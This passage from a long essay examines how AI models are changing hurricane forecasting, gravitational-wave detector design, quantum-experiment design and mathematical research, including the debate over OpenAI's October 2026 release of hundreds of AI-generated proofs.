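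So the physical model no longer looks like the safer choice for record heat. The study covers one year and doesn't test storms or extreme rain. It also included no human forecasters, so it can't show whether a meteorologist would have improved on either kind of model.

### Forecasters against DeepMind on hurricanes

Hurricanes do allow that comparison, because the US National Hurricane Center grades its official forecasts against the models after each season. Every six hours, it forecasts each storm's position and strength up to five days ahead. Its forecasts were improving fast before AI arrived. *Forecast Verification Report, 2024 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi and Martinez, 2025) reports that the center's track errors for Atlantic storms in 2024 were the lowest on record at every lead time.

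The National Hurricane Center first used AI models in its operations in 2025. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecast Verification Report, 2025 Hurricane Season* that the center's official track forecasts beat every model except DeepMind's. DeepMind's model was slightly better in the Atlantic up to three days ahead, and better in the eastern Pacific from two to five days ahead. The two were about equally accurate in forecasting the strength of Atlantic storms.

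The gap has since widened. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that DeepMind's track forecasts were up to 30% more accurate than the official ones at five days in the season to 6 September. These figures include no Atlantic hurricanes, because there were none until October. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models first predicted that a later storm, Hurricane Isaias, would head towards Louisiana, while DeepMind's predicted from the start that it would hit the western Florida Panhandle, as it did.

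The forecasters could see DeepMind's forecasts and would have produced more accurate tracks by copying them. Not copying them was reasonable in 2025, since the model was new and nobody could know that it would turn out best. The center normally relies on a blend of good models for this reason. By September 2026 the model had a full season's record, and relying on the blend was making five-day forecasts considerably less accurate.

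A forecaster could still be useful by knowing which AI model to distrust. ECMWF's AIFS predicted storm tracks about as well as DeepMind's model in 2025, but it underestimated storms' strength so badly that a simple forecast from past averages would have been better. In August 2026 ECMWF introduced a correction that cut this error to a third in tests on the 2025 storms. Lowry notes that the correction applies only to the single forecast, not yet to the ensemble, which professionals use more.

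The official forecasts have also been better than the models at predicting rapid intensification, when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots (about 35 miles per hour) in a day. Over the 2023 to 2025 seasons, the center caught more of these cases than the models did. It also had a higher threat score, which penalizes false alarms as well as misses. This is the clearest case of forecasters adding accuracy where it matters. But most of that period was before DeepMind's model came into use, so the advantage may not last.

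AI models can also influence how forecasters make their predictions. In October 2025 Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica as one of the strongest storms of the year. Four days earlier, the National Hurricane Center had predicted that a major hurricane would cross the west of the island, with a track error of only 11 nautical miles, according to slides from NOAA, its parent agency. WPLG Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025) reports that DeepMind's model gave forecasters the confidence to issue unusually aggressive forecasts.

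### Steadiness and advice

The center deliberately gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady. A model's forecast can swing from one side of a coast to the other and back within a day, and a county can't start and cancel an evacuation every six hours. Forecasters therefore move the official track gradually until they are sure a shift is real. Lowry gives the example of Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September 2026. DeepMind's forecasts had by far the smallest errors, but its early ones jumped around far more than the official ones.

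Cangialosi and colleagues measured how accurate forecasts four and five days ahead were, and how much they changed from one issue to the next. From 2023 to 2025, the official Atlantic forecasts changed less than those of a leading blend of models that was equally accurate. Human forecasters made a measurable contribution by keeping the forecasts steadier, but a program might do the same by averaging the last few runs of DeepMind's model. A fair test would compare the forecasters with such a program.

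Novak and colleagues distinguish between the *quality* of a forecast, which is how closely it matches the weather, and its *value*, which is how much it helps the people who use it. The Weather Service increasingly describes its job in terms of value, under the name "decision support". Michael Brennan, the hurricane center's director, told Meszaros that forecasters provide continuity and translate a storm forecast into hazards. The public needs to know about flooding and wind at particular places more than the position of the storm's centre.

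Suppose a port can secure its cranes for $50,000 and would lose $1 million if a storm caught them unsecured. It should secure them whenever the chance of damaging wind is above 5%. If the job takes a full day, the port needs that probability at least a day ahead, so a more accurate forecast twelve hours before the storm wouldn't help. A forecaster who has worked this out with the port's managers can call them when the chance reaches 6%, even though damaging wind would still be listed as unlikely in a general forecast.

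A warehouse where the precautions cost more and prevent less would have a higher threshold, like the older of the two patients considering a biopsy. Public warnings, however, have to use one rule for everybody. The hurricane center issues a watch about 48 hours before it expects tropical-storm winds or a storm surge, and a warning at 36 hours. The UK's Met Office bases the colour of its warnings on how likely the weather is and how much harm it could do.

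Flood forecasting has moved in the same direction. The Weather Prediction Center's publication list includes a 2022 paper on developing decision support with emergency managers.

The optimistic account of experts' future fits forecasting well, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence on forecast accuracy. Verification reports measure how accurately forecasts predicted a storm's track and strength. They don't record whether an emergency manager who spoke to a forecaster made a better decision than one who read the model's output. Once the port has its 5% threshold, a program could send the alert. The forecaster's lasting contribution would be to help the managers set the threshold and persuade them to act on it while the sky is still clear.

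One of the danger signs Snellman had listed was that forecasters were working "more as communicators and less as meteorologists". It matters whether someone can communicate forecasts well without working as a meteorologist. Forecasters already have to explain predictions without knowing how they were produced. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told Meszaros that relying on AI models makes meteorologists a little uncomfortable because they like to know why an answer is right. Forecasters can tell a mayor what the model predicts and how often it has been right before, but not why it predicts that the storm will turn.

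### Fewer forecasters, for other reasons

The Weather Service has lost many employees because of federal cuts, not AI. The cuts removed more than 600 people in 2025, according to Harvey (2026), in *National Weather Service in ‘transition’ as hurricane season begins*. The service then got permission to hire 450 and had hired about 274 by June 2026, leaving it more than 300 below its level at the start of 2025. CBS News' *National Weather Service faces hurricane season with less experienced staff, missing data* puts the loss at about 15% of staff and describes hundreds of the new jobs as entry-level.

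These figures can't show how many forecasters a service with good AI models needs, but they do show that the models still depend on people to collect measurements. Some short-staffed offices cut back their twice-daily launches of weather balloons, whose measurements go into forecasting models around the world. Most have resumed both launches, but some still miss them or launch late, and by June 2026 the Weather Service had not studied the effect in detail. Cangialosi and colleagues believe that extra measurements, including those from aircraft that fly into storms, explain why track forecasts are more accurate when US coastal warnings are in force.

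The departures also took away many of the people who would have trained the new recruits. Alan Gerard, a meteorologist who retired in 2025 after 35 years at NOAA, told Harvey that losing so many mentors at once was a real concern.

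## Gravitational-wave detectors designed by an algorithm

Weather forecasters gradually lost the job of making forecasts as the models improved, but the physicists Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari chose to hand over the central part of their work. They had a computer design gravitational-wave detectors, but they still chose what to detect and worked to find out why the designs were good.

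Gravitational waves are ripples in space from violent events such as the collision of two black holes. The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO), which has one detector in Washington State and one in Louisiana, first detected them in 2015. Each detector is L-shaped, with arms four kilometres long. In the corner, a half-transparent mirror called a beamsplitter sends half of a laser beam down each arm, and mirrors send the light back. The returning beams are almost exactly out of step, so they cancel and the output stays dark. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*, a passing wave changes the length of one arm relative to the other by less than the width of a proton. The beams then no longer cancel completely, so a little light comes out.

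Light limits how small a change the detector can pick up. Photons arrive irregularly, which makes the output flicker, and they also push the mirrors at random. A stronger laser reduces the flicker but disturbs the mirrors more. Designers have worked around this by adding mirrors and, more recently, by using "squeezed" light, which has less random variation in one property in exchange for more in another. *Generative Optical Design*, a web page from Adhikari's Caltech Experimental Gravity group, estimates that people have explored perhaps ten fundamentally different layouts in sixty years.

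### Turning design into a search

Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) estimate in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (published in *Physical Review X* in 2025) that a laser and ten mirrors or beamsplitters allow more than 100 million layouts. Nobody can test them all, and a program can't move smoothly from one to another, because a mirror is either there or not. Optimisation works much better on numbers that can change a little at a time, because the program can then calculate which small changes would help.

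The three physicists therefore started from a single layout that contains many others. It is a grid of cells, each with four mirrors around either a beamsplitter or a device that routes light differently depending on its direction. Laser light or squeezed light enters from three sides, and a detector sits on the fourth. A fully transparent mirror has no effect, so the program can turn the grid into LIGO's layout or a new one by adjusting how transparent each part is. A three-by-three grid has up to 187 adjustable numbers, including the power of the lasers, the mass of the mirrors and the distances between them.

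For each design, an existing simulator called Finesse calculates the weakest wave the instrument could detect at each of 100 frequencies. The program tries to minimize an objective function, which is the average of the logarithms of these values plus a penalty if too much light would pass through or bounce off a part, or reach the sensitive light detector. Other limits apply from the start. For example, light paths can be no longer than LIGO's four kilometres, and the mirrors must weigh between 10 grams and 200 kilograms.

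Even the logarithm involves a choice, because it gives the same score to a design that doubles the sensitivity at every frequency and one that quadruples it at half the frequencies and leaves the rest unchanged. An astronomer whose source appears only at the unchanged frequencies would benefit only from the first design.

The search program, Urania, begins with thousands of designs, many with random settings. It improves a thousand at a time in small steps, choosing the better ones more often and adding some random changes to get out of dead ends. It also removes parts that make no difference. The designs barely improved for long periods, then jumped ahead when a new strategy appeared. The search took about 1.5 million hours of processor time.

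Urania is a numerical optimiser rather than a neural network, and its designs specify the position and transparency of every mirror. The physicists still couldn't see why the designs worked. Adhikari told Quanta Magazine that the first ones looked like "alien things", with no sense of symmetry or beauty. After the automatic clean-up, the physicists simplified the most promising designs further. For instance, where a group of mirrors only delayed the light slightly, they replaced it with a single mirror that did the same.

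### How much better the designs are

Krenn and colleagues compared the algorithm's designs with LIGO Voyager, a planned successor to current detectors. To make the comparison fair, they first had a computer tune more than 50 of Voyager's settings for each astronomical target, so that a design could outperform Voyager only by having a better layout. According to the paper's breakdown, 59 designs did so, although the paper elsewhere gives the total as 50.

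| Target | Frequencies (hertz) | Winning designs | Largest gain in sensitivity over tuned Voyager | Over original Voyager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General use, such as black hole mergers | 20–5,000 | 7 | 4.2 times | 6.8 times |
| Black holes from the earliest stars | 10–30 | 10 | 2.2 times | 9.5 times |
| Supernovae (exploding stars) | 200–1,000 | 3 | 4.0 times | 5.0 times |
| Neutron stars just after they merge | 800–3,000 | 39 | 5.3 times | 9.0 times |

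In the lowest range, much of the gain over the original Voyager seems to have come from tuning the human-designed layout, since the new layouts improved on the tuned version by only a factor of 2.2.

These are the largest gains, and the averages are lower. On average, the best supernova design is 1.6 times as sensitive as the tuned Voyager, and the best design for merged neutron stars is 4.1 times as sensitive. But a detector that is twice as sensitive can detect the same event twice as far away, so it covers eight times the volume of space. If events are spread evenly, a detector 4.1 times as sensitive would therefore detect about 69 times as many. Caltech Experimental Gravity gives a lower figure of about 50.

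All of these gains come from simulations, and the main comparison covers only noise from the light and the lasers. The physicists also checked their simplified designs for thermal noise, which comes from the random motion of atoms in the mirrors' coatings. Some designs had very short cavities, the spaces between mirrors where light bounces back and forth, and these had far too much thermal noise. The physicists raised the minimum cavity length from 10 centimetres to 5 metres and optimised the designs again. Longer cavities allow a wider beam on each mirror, which averages out more of the motion. This human check clearly improved the result, but it was itself a calculation that a later search could include from the start.

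The general-use design also needs better mirror coatings to reach its full advantage at low frequencies. Readjusting the lasers and the squeezed light can correct most small manufacturing errors, but a few parts would have to be made very precisely. The search did not address how to keep all the mirrors aligned. However, Krenn and colleagues believe that most of the designs could fit into the existing LIGO sites without new kilometre-long vacuum tubes.

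Adhikari's estimate for the real LIGO is much smaller than the figures in the table. He told Quanta Magazine that the detectors would have been 10% to 15% more sensitive if the algorithm's ideas had been available when they were built. Even that would have let LIGO cover a volume of space a third to a half larger.

A full-size test would take many years, but an experiment designed by a related program, PyTheus, has already worked in the lab. Krenn's student Sören Arlt used PyTheus to look for a way to entangle two particles of light that had never met. Entangled particles share a single quantum state. The program's design looked nothing like the standard one from 1993, and Krenn was convinced it was wrong. A separate mathematical analysis showed that it was right, and in December 2024 a team led by Xiao-Song Ma at Nanjing University reported building it successfully.

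### How one design works

The physicists worked out how the best general-use detector achieves its sensitivity:

1. Each arm has its own laser. Voyager would use one 152-watt laser and divide its beam between the arms. In the new design, two 36-watt lasers shine straight into the arms, and their light first meets at the beamsplitter in the corner.
2. The beamsplitter has two outputs, and the lasers are exactly out of step. The ordinary laser light therefore has opposite signs at the two outputs, while the signal from a gravitational wave has the same sign at both. A mirror closes one output and sends its light back. At the other output, the laser light then cancels and the signal adds up.
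3. The signal next enters an extra cavity three kilometres long. Random changes in brightness have pushed the mirrors in the arms, and this has shifted the timing of the light waves, so the two kinds of disturbance are related. The cavity adjusts each frequency by a different amount, in such a way that they largely cancel at the detector.
4. A small part of the light leaks back from the cavity into the arms. Its pressure acts like a weak spring on the mirrors and makes the detector 1.4 times as sensitive at 30 hertz as it would be without the leak.

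The third step closely resembles "variational readout", a method theorists had proposed about two decades earlier. Their proposal didn't include the leak in the fourth step. Quanta Magazine reports that it took months to work out what the three-kilometre addition did, and that Adhikari's team then linked it to old ideas of Russian physicists that nobody had tried in an experiment. Adhikari said he would have called the design ridiculous if a student had brought it to him.

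The physicists tested their explanation by changing the design in the simulator. They replaced its unusual arms and lasers with Voyager's, and the response to a wave stayed the same, as they had predicted. Being able to predict the effect of a change is part of understanding a result. They ran a similar test on the supernova design, which has two 10-gram mirrors in a short cavity. When they gave every mirror infinite mass, so that light could no longer push it, the signal became about a thousand times weaker. This showed that the light's pressure on the mirrors produced most of the amplification.

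The third design the researchers explained, for observing merged neutron stars, was the least intuitive. They deliberately chose a simpler version with half the sensitivity, which reduces the volume of space it covers to about an eighth. Nobody knows whether they could have fully explained the original without simplifying it.

The paper explains only these three designs in detail. The physicists examined several others and found that the vast majority use the same arrangement of lasers and arms, but they published most of the collection, called the Gravitational Wave Detector Zoo, for others to study. In *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events*, a statement about the 2025 publication, the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light describes many of the tricks as "still completely alien" to the researchers. Klimesch (2026), in *Computational Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational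 Wave Detectors*, argues that to make use of such designs, physicists will need new tools for analysing them.

### A different goal gives a different machine

Urania designed different instruments for different frequency ranges, and none was best for everything. A detector built to observe merged neutron stars could show how matter behaves at extreme densities. One built for low frequencies could find very distant black holes and help measure how fast the universe is expanding. The algorithm can show how sensitive each instrument would be, but not which of these goals is worth building a detector for.

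Adhikari said he would most like to discover something that no one has imagined, and that physicists should have "no prejudice" about what the universe makes. But an objective function always reflects some prejudice, because it sets how much each frequency counts. The general-use target reflects the least, but it still excludes frequencies below 20 hertz and above 5,000.

The details of the objective also matter. When the physicists scored designs at fewer than 100 frequencies, Urania produced detectors that were extremely sensitive at exactly those frequencies and much less so in between. This is another example of Goodhart's law, and only someone who knew what a useful detector looks like could recognise that the high scores came from a fault in the test. The limit on cavity length also affected the designs. With a minimum of 10 centimetres, the search favoured tiny cavities that were too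 noisy to use. A minimum of 5 metres ruled these out.

Krenn and colleagues say their approach suits problems with an enormous number of possible designs, a reliable and fairly fast simulator, and a well-defined objective. Here people supplied the simulator and the objective, and later work has mostly automated the search for designs. In *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors* (2025), Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the slow simulator, then checked its best designs with the simulator itself. On a grid of nine cells, this method reached a set level of sensitivity in about three and a half hours instead of 32. *Co-design of ground-based gravitational wave detector networks* (2026) describes a program that learns by trial and error to choose designs within "human-imposed boundaries".

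Feng, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *ADAPT for Science*, went further and let AI agents rewrite the search procedure. The agents, which used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, chose where each search should start and how it should proceed. On eight detector layouts the agents hadn't seen before, the resulting designs scored an average of 0.204, where lower is better, compared with 0.452 for the best standard optimiser in the same time. The objective and the physical limits stayed fixed.

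That experiment also provides a rare measurement of what expert guidance adds. Without instructions specific to the science, the agents' average score worsened from 0.204 to 0.303, and their results were worse on all eight layouts. Subject knowledge therefore improved the search even when the models were strong. However, eight layouts in one field are a small sample, and a later model might not need the guidance.

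### Three ways a machine can help people understand

In the Max Planck statement, Krenn said that machines can now find solutions beyond human ability, and that people's job is to work out what the machines did. He and his colleagues had already examined what such understanding might involve in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (Krenn, Pollice and colleagues, 2022). The paper draws on the philosophy of science and on dozens of scientists' stories about learning from computers, and distinguishes three roles for a machine.

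As a "computational microscope", a computer program shows people something they could not otherwise observe. The Finesse simulator did this when the physicists gave the mirrors infinite mass, which no laboratory can do. As a "resource of inspiration", a program produces a surprising result that gives people a new idea, as Urania did with its leaking cavity. In both roles the scientists do the understanding, so the test applies to them. They should be able to see an idea's consequences without an exact calculation, which is de Regt and Dieks's criterion, and to use the idea in a new setting.

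Krenn's earlier programs show that the form of the output affects how easily people pass this test. Scientific American reports that he and his colleagues needed days or weeks to understand designs from his first program, MELVIN, but understood those from its successor, Theseus, almost at once. When they finally understood one of MELVIN's solutions, they could immediately generalise it.

The third role is an "agent of understanding", a machine that itself understands. None existed in 2022. Such a machine would have to recognise consequences and apply ideas in the same way, and pass its understanding on to a human expert. Krenn, Pollice and colleagues propose a test with a teacher, who may be a person or a machine, a human student and a human referee. The teacher explains a theory to the student, and the referee questions the teacher and student separately. If the referee finds their explanations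 equally good in a variety of situations, the teacher counts as understanding the theory. A language model might teach a familiar theory by repeating textbooks, so an unexplained design from the detector collection would be a harder and fairer subject for the test.

Understanding a detector's design can help people build it, even though the finished detector would work whether or not anyone could explain it. The general-use design has two lasers that must stay in step with extraordinary precision, which may be beyond current technology. Because the physicists knew what the lasers were for, they could propose using a single laser instead, splitting its beam near the corner and steering half into each arm.

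Urania's objective did not account for how hard it is to keep two lasers in step, which the physicists knew from their experience with real detectors. A penalty for using two lasers might have led the search to a similar solution without anyone understanding it, but somebody would first have had to realise that the lasers were a problem.

### Asking for a rule instead of a design

People can ask the machine for a general rule that they can read, instead of explaining its designs one at a time. Arlt, Duan and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with polygons in *Meta-Designing Quantum Experiments with Language Models*. A program that follows the rule "draw a line, turn by 360 degrees divided by N, and repeat N times" can draw a regular polygon with any number of sides, instead of only a figure with seven, and it is easy to see why it works.

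They wanted programs of this kind for experiments that put particles of light into particular entangled states. Many such states come in families, with versions for four particles, six, eight and so on. A rule for the whole family removes the need to design each experiment separately, which soon becomes impractical because the number of possible set-ups grows rapidly as particles are added.

Finding a program whose experiments produce a given family of states is very hard, but calculating the states from a program is straightforward. Arlt and colleagues therefore generated 56 million random programs, calculated the first three states each one produces, and trained a small language model to work backwards from three states to a Python program.

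The researchers tried the model on 20 families that interest physicists, and kept the best of the 800 to 2,500 programs it wrote for each:

- For six families, a program produced the right states for larger numbers of particles too. People already knew rules for four of these families, and the other two rules were new.
- For another six, it got the first three states right and then continued differently from what the researchers intended.
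- For the remaining eight, it failed to match even the first three.

The model found all four known rules, but new rules for only two of the 16 families without a known one. Some of the other 14 may have no rule that works with the number of particles allowed. The two new rules were easy to read because the experiments for larger states repeat the same building blocks.

The failures in the middle group come from the goal as much as from the model's ability. Three examples don't determine a pattern. The sequence 1, 2, 4 can continue with 8 if each number doubles, or with 7 if the steps grow by one. Training rewarded the model for matching three states, and it did so, but the researchers had a particular continuation in mind. They suggest that these programs may describe families of states that nobody has studied, in which case a program that fails the original goal could be a discovery.

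*Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in 2026. Gragera Garcés (2026), in *Meta-design*, reports that nobody had yet run the new experiments in a laboratory, and that the model can't check its own programs, so the researchers have to simulate the results. The model also found a completely different rule for a family that people had already solved. Arlt told her that physicists now think less about how to assemble the components and more about what "the space of possible configurations" should look like. The researchers think the method could also work for gravitational-wave detectors, which would give physicists a rule to study instead of 59 separate puzzles.

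Krenn's group has also begun to automate choosing what to look for. Arlt, Gu and Krenn (2025) describe AI-Mandel, a system of language-model agents that comes up with ideas for quantum experiments and turns them into concrete designs. They call it a prototype of an AI physicist, and say that building it exposed problems that must be solved before machines can match human scientists.

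## Hundreds of AI-generated proofs released to mathematicians in October 2026

Krenn and his colleagues explained three of their detector designs in detail and published most of the others for physicists to study. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI gave mathematicians a much larger collection of machine results to make sense of, releasing 722 papers on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics. The papers came from an internal model that people outside the company couldn't use.

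*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI classed 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. OpenAI supplied complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results. It withdrew three proofs in the first four days, and 14 others needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. For some results this check is short. One paper proves that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, and the bound is a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis, whose proof followed in November. The written argument is 199 pages long, but the formal statement of the result takes only nine lines and uses the definition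 of the function from Lean's standard mathematical library.

Other results take longer to check because they depend on each other. A 62-page paper settles whether any algorithm can tell, for every equation like y² = x³ − 2, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof uses two new theorems from the same release, so checking it means checking those too.

The results were cheap to produce. Most came from a single prompt to a single agent, Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The average result used about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing, which Leech and colleagues put very roughly at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the cost per result including failures was about eleven times as high, or roughly $1,000 to $11,000.

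### Who chose the problems

OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 open problems. It made progress on 9% of them and fully solved about 6%. An earlier announcement gave a success rate of 45%. The two figures may cover different sets of problems, and a lab can raise its rate substantially by choosing problems that look easier. OpenAI didn't explain in its announcement how it chose the 4,000.

Mathematicians had already done much of the goal-setting by formulating these problems and treating them as worth solving. Like First Proof, the release therefore tested whether a machine could answer questions that people had posed. But the ranking of the problems is now partly automated. Leech and colleagues count apparent proofs for 90 of the "top 500" open problems, and AI systems had drawn up that list.

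OpenAI's best-known result of the autumn concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million, asks whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds becoming infinite. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account. On 1 September the company heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and it set its new model to work on all the open ones, along with a few other important problems. About 88 hours after the first agents started, they had shown that a flow can break down, or "blow up", under a smooth outside force. Checking the proof in Lean took another 17 hours.

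The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI started only after it heard about his unpublished work with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI says nobody there saw that work before its release, although it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models.

A rumour that a problem has been solved can be valuable because it suggests where spending heavily on computing might succeed. Willison estimates that OpenAI's whole effort would have cost $15 million at the public prices of its GPT-6 Astra model. He compares the situation to computer security, where hearing that a program has an unpatched fault can be enough for someone to set agents to find it. If mathematics now works the same way, labs may choose problems based on what their rivals seem to have solved, and a mathematician who mentions progress to a colleague may start a race to solve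 the problem.

Sergiu Klainerman, a Princeton mathematician who works on equations of this kind, also criticized the choice of problem. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) calls the solution technically impressive but thinks it teaches little about real fluids. The flows that blow up are extremely complicated and probably unstable, so a slight disturbance might prevent the blow-up. He would rather know whether flows stay smooth from all but a few exceptional starting conditions. Terence Tao reported in November 2026 that Buckmaster and Alpöge had since proved blow-up with no outside force at all. That removes one artificial feature, but Klainerman's question about typical flows is still open.

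### Five stages from a proof to a textbook

Tao wrote his essay on the goals of mathematics in August, before these releases, but it describes the difficulty they created. He presents the goals as five successive stages: generating a proof, verifying it, writing it up, getting other mathematicians to accept it, and making it part of the standard theory.

AI has greatly sped up the first stage and, with Lean, much of the second. The later stages still depend on experts, who can read only so many papers, so a backlog of proofs builds up. Lean proofs reduce the checking but don't clear the backlog, because a correct result still needs a readable explanation. Tao calls this problem "proof indigestion". Journals, prizes and hiring committees developed when proofs were scarce, and he expects them to work badly when proofs are abundant.

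Unchecked AI-generated proofs had begun to accumulate before October. An online database of Erdős's problems contained dozens of AI-generated proofs. For a substantial number of them, no expert had volunteered to check the argument and vouch for it, and several of the people who submitted proofs said they weren't qualified to check them.

Solving problems faster can also mean that the work no longer serves other goals, such as learning and teaching. Someone who spent five years on a hard problem might train several students along the way. When a model solves it in three hours, nobody has spent those years learning or teaching, so a field could solve far more problems and train fewer people.

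Tao finds that AI-written mathematics has nearly perfect spelling and grammar but tends to explain trivial steps at length and the new idea too briefly. He expects this to improve, but warns that a proof can also be too polished. A human author who struggled with one step usually leaves traces, such as an apology, an unusually careful lemma or a change of notation, which show the reader where to slow down. If a model makes every step look equally easy, the reader loses these signs, and the proof is hard to learn from even though it is pleasant to read.

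Tao illustrates this with a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain that he covered with frustrated notes when he was young. By struggling through such papers, he learned how Bourgain thought, and in time he began to seek them out. Not every obscure paper teaches this much, and most of Bourgain's readers probably learned less than Tao did. Authors can help readers by describing their false starts, but OpenAI provided summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of its results.

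In a 1994 essay that Tao quotes, the mathematician William Thurston wrote that mathematicians succeed if their work "enables people to understand and think more clearly and effectively about math", and that they aren't trying to meet a production quota of theorems. On this view, a proof is one means of producing understanding, so having many correct proofs isn't enough.

Klainerman gives an example of the difference. In the 1820s Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using roots can solve equations of the fifth degree or higher. That settled the problem, so a system that only settled open problems would have stopped there. Évariste Galois then showed why no such formula exists, by relating the question to the symmetries of an equation's solutions. Mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's proof, but Galois's theory became fundamental to algebra and much else.

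Tao therefore proposes a strict rule that authors who can't give a clear, expert-level talk on a result shouldn't publish it, even if a computer has checked every step. The rule protects readers' time, but if a company follows it and keeps a solution secret, other people may spend years on a problem that has already been solved.

### What an advisory group asked of OpenAI

In September, OpenAI had said that a model it began training on 28 August had solved more than 100 long-standing problems. It wrote in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the pace had surprised its own mathematicians. The company had approached several outside mathematicians about an advisory board, but they and OpenAI agreed to set up an independent group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton instead.

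This group, AGMAI, has nine members, including Tim Gowers, who had helped check the Erdős result, and the physicist Edward Witten. Its members are unpaid and have no power over any company. Hairer (2026) adds in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that they have signed nothing that limits what they can say in public, apart from the usual duty to protect confidential information.

The group asked mathematicians what a responsible release would look like and received more than 600 replies. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (AGMAI, 2026), the group first asks labs to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists can't use. The rest is advice for labs that do it anyway. A mathematician who fully understands a result should publish it and give talks in the usual way. If nobody fully understands it, the lab should release it promptly but must also help people understand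 it.

OpenAI released its papers a week later and described how it had done so in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The company said it had drawn on the group's advice, some of which it followed.

| AGMAI's recommendation | OpenAI's release of 6 October |
|---|---|
| Report how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Gave the number of problems attempted |
| Publish the prompts and a summary of the reasoning for each result | Did so for ten results |
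| Formalise proofs as far as possible | Supplied complete Lean proofs for 42%, with more to follow |
| Use a repository that no AI lab controls | Used its own GitHub repository and said it was exploring alternatives |
| Pay for work on understanding, but let existing nonprofits choose the projects | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

AGMAI's last recommendation is that labs pay for work to understand the results without setting the goals of that work. A company that chose which results to study might favour those that best advertise its models.

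Some mathematicians rejected the whole exercise. The day after the release, the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) said that OpenAI had used the advisory group to make its release look legitimate while ignoring the group's first request. It called the release "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. OpenAI says it is continuing because testing its internal models on mathematics helps it develop research tools, and that it is working towards releasing the model. The association's objection concerns who directs mathematics, so it would remain even if every proof were correct.

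Universities can also change what they reward. Later in October, 32 mathematicians met at Harvard to discuss how the profession should adapt. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that departments give more credit for work other than new theorems, including exposition and contributions to large collaborations. It also recommends that experts in each subject guide the building of libraries of formal proofs. Tao similarly argues for giving less prestige to whoever solves a problem first and more to people who referee, explain and reorganise results. The Harvard group admits that its proposals may mean more work for faculty for a while.

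### Raw research data

OpenAI changed its approach for its next release, on 26 October. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced three results and described the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". One result concerned the Kakeya conjecture in harmonic analysis, another disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis in computer science, and the third concerned the mathematical foundations of quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that holds quarks together. OpenAI asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who would organise groups to study the results and advise on how to release them.

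The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false values satisfies every condition in a list, where a typical condition is "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". With n variables there are 2^n combinations to try. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that every algorithm needs about 2^(cn) steps for some fixed number c above zero. Under the hypothesis, a clever algorithm might halve the exponent from n to n/2, but further improvements could not bring it ever closer to zero as a share of n.

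OpenAI's model found a method that does. Apart from less important factors, its exponent is n log log n / √(log n). With logarithms to base 2, that is three quarters of n when n is 2^64 and less than a third of n when n is 2^1024. This fraction keeps falling towards zero as n grows, so no fixed c can work. Anthropic released its own refutation soon afterwards.

Three experts, Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams, agreed to verify and study OpenAI's proof. Impagliazzo and Paturi had proposed the hypothesis that it refutes. On 7 November their field was still waiting for a considered judgment, according to *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026). Confirming the refutation no longer depended on that judgment, because OpenAI had released a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis.

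Other researchers started work without waiting for an organised group. Two days after the release, Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had already posted follow-up proofs. Both gave up some of the algorithm's speed for simplicity. Fortnow advises readers who want to understand the result to start with O'Donnell's version rather than the original. By 28 November, Cook (2026) had pointed to a proof that needs only elementary methods, in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

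Bernardo Subercaseaux noticed that the result gives ordinary computers a somewhat faster way to simulate an imaginary machine that always guesses correctly. Researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard, such as finding a large group of people in a network who all know each other. Those arguments no longer hold, although the problems may still be hard for other reasons. Somebody will have to work out which conclusions can be saved.

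In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated how large a problem must be before the new method does anything new, a question OpenAI's paper had left open. Using the paper's own settings, he found that the version with the best bound tries every combination unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. The observable universe has only about 2^266 atoms. The method therefore has no effect on computing in practice, though it changes what computer scientists believe about the limits of computation. Szeider also read the formal statement in Lean and confirmed that it expresses the intended result.

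### What people added to other results

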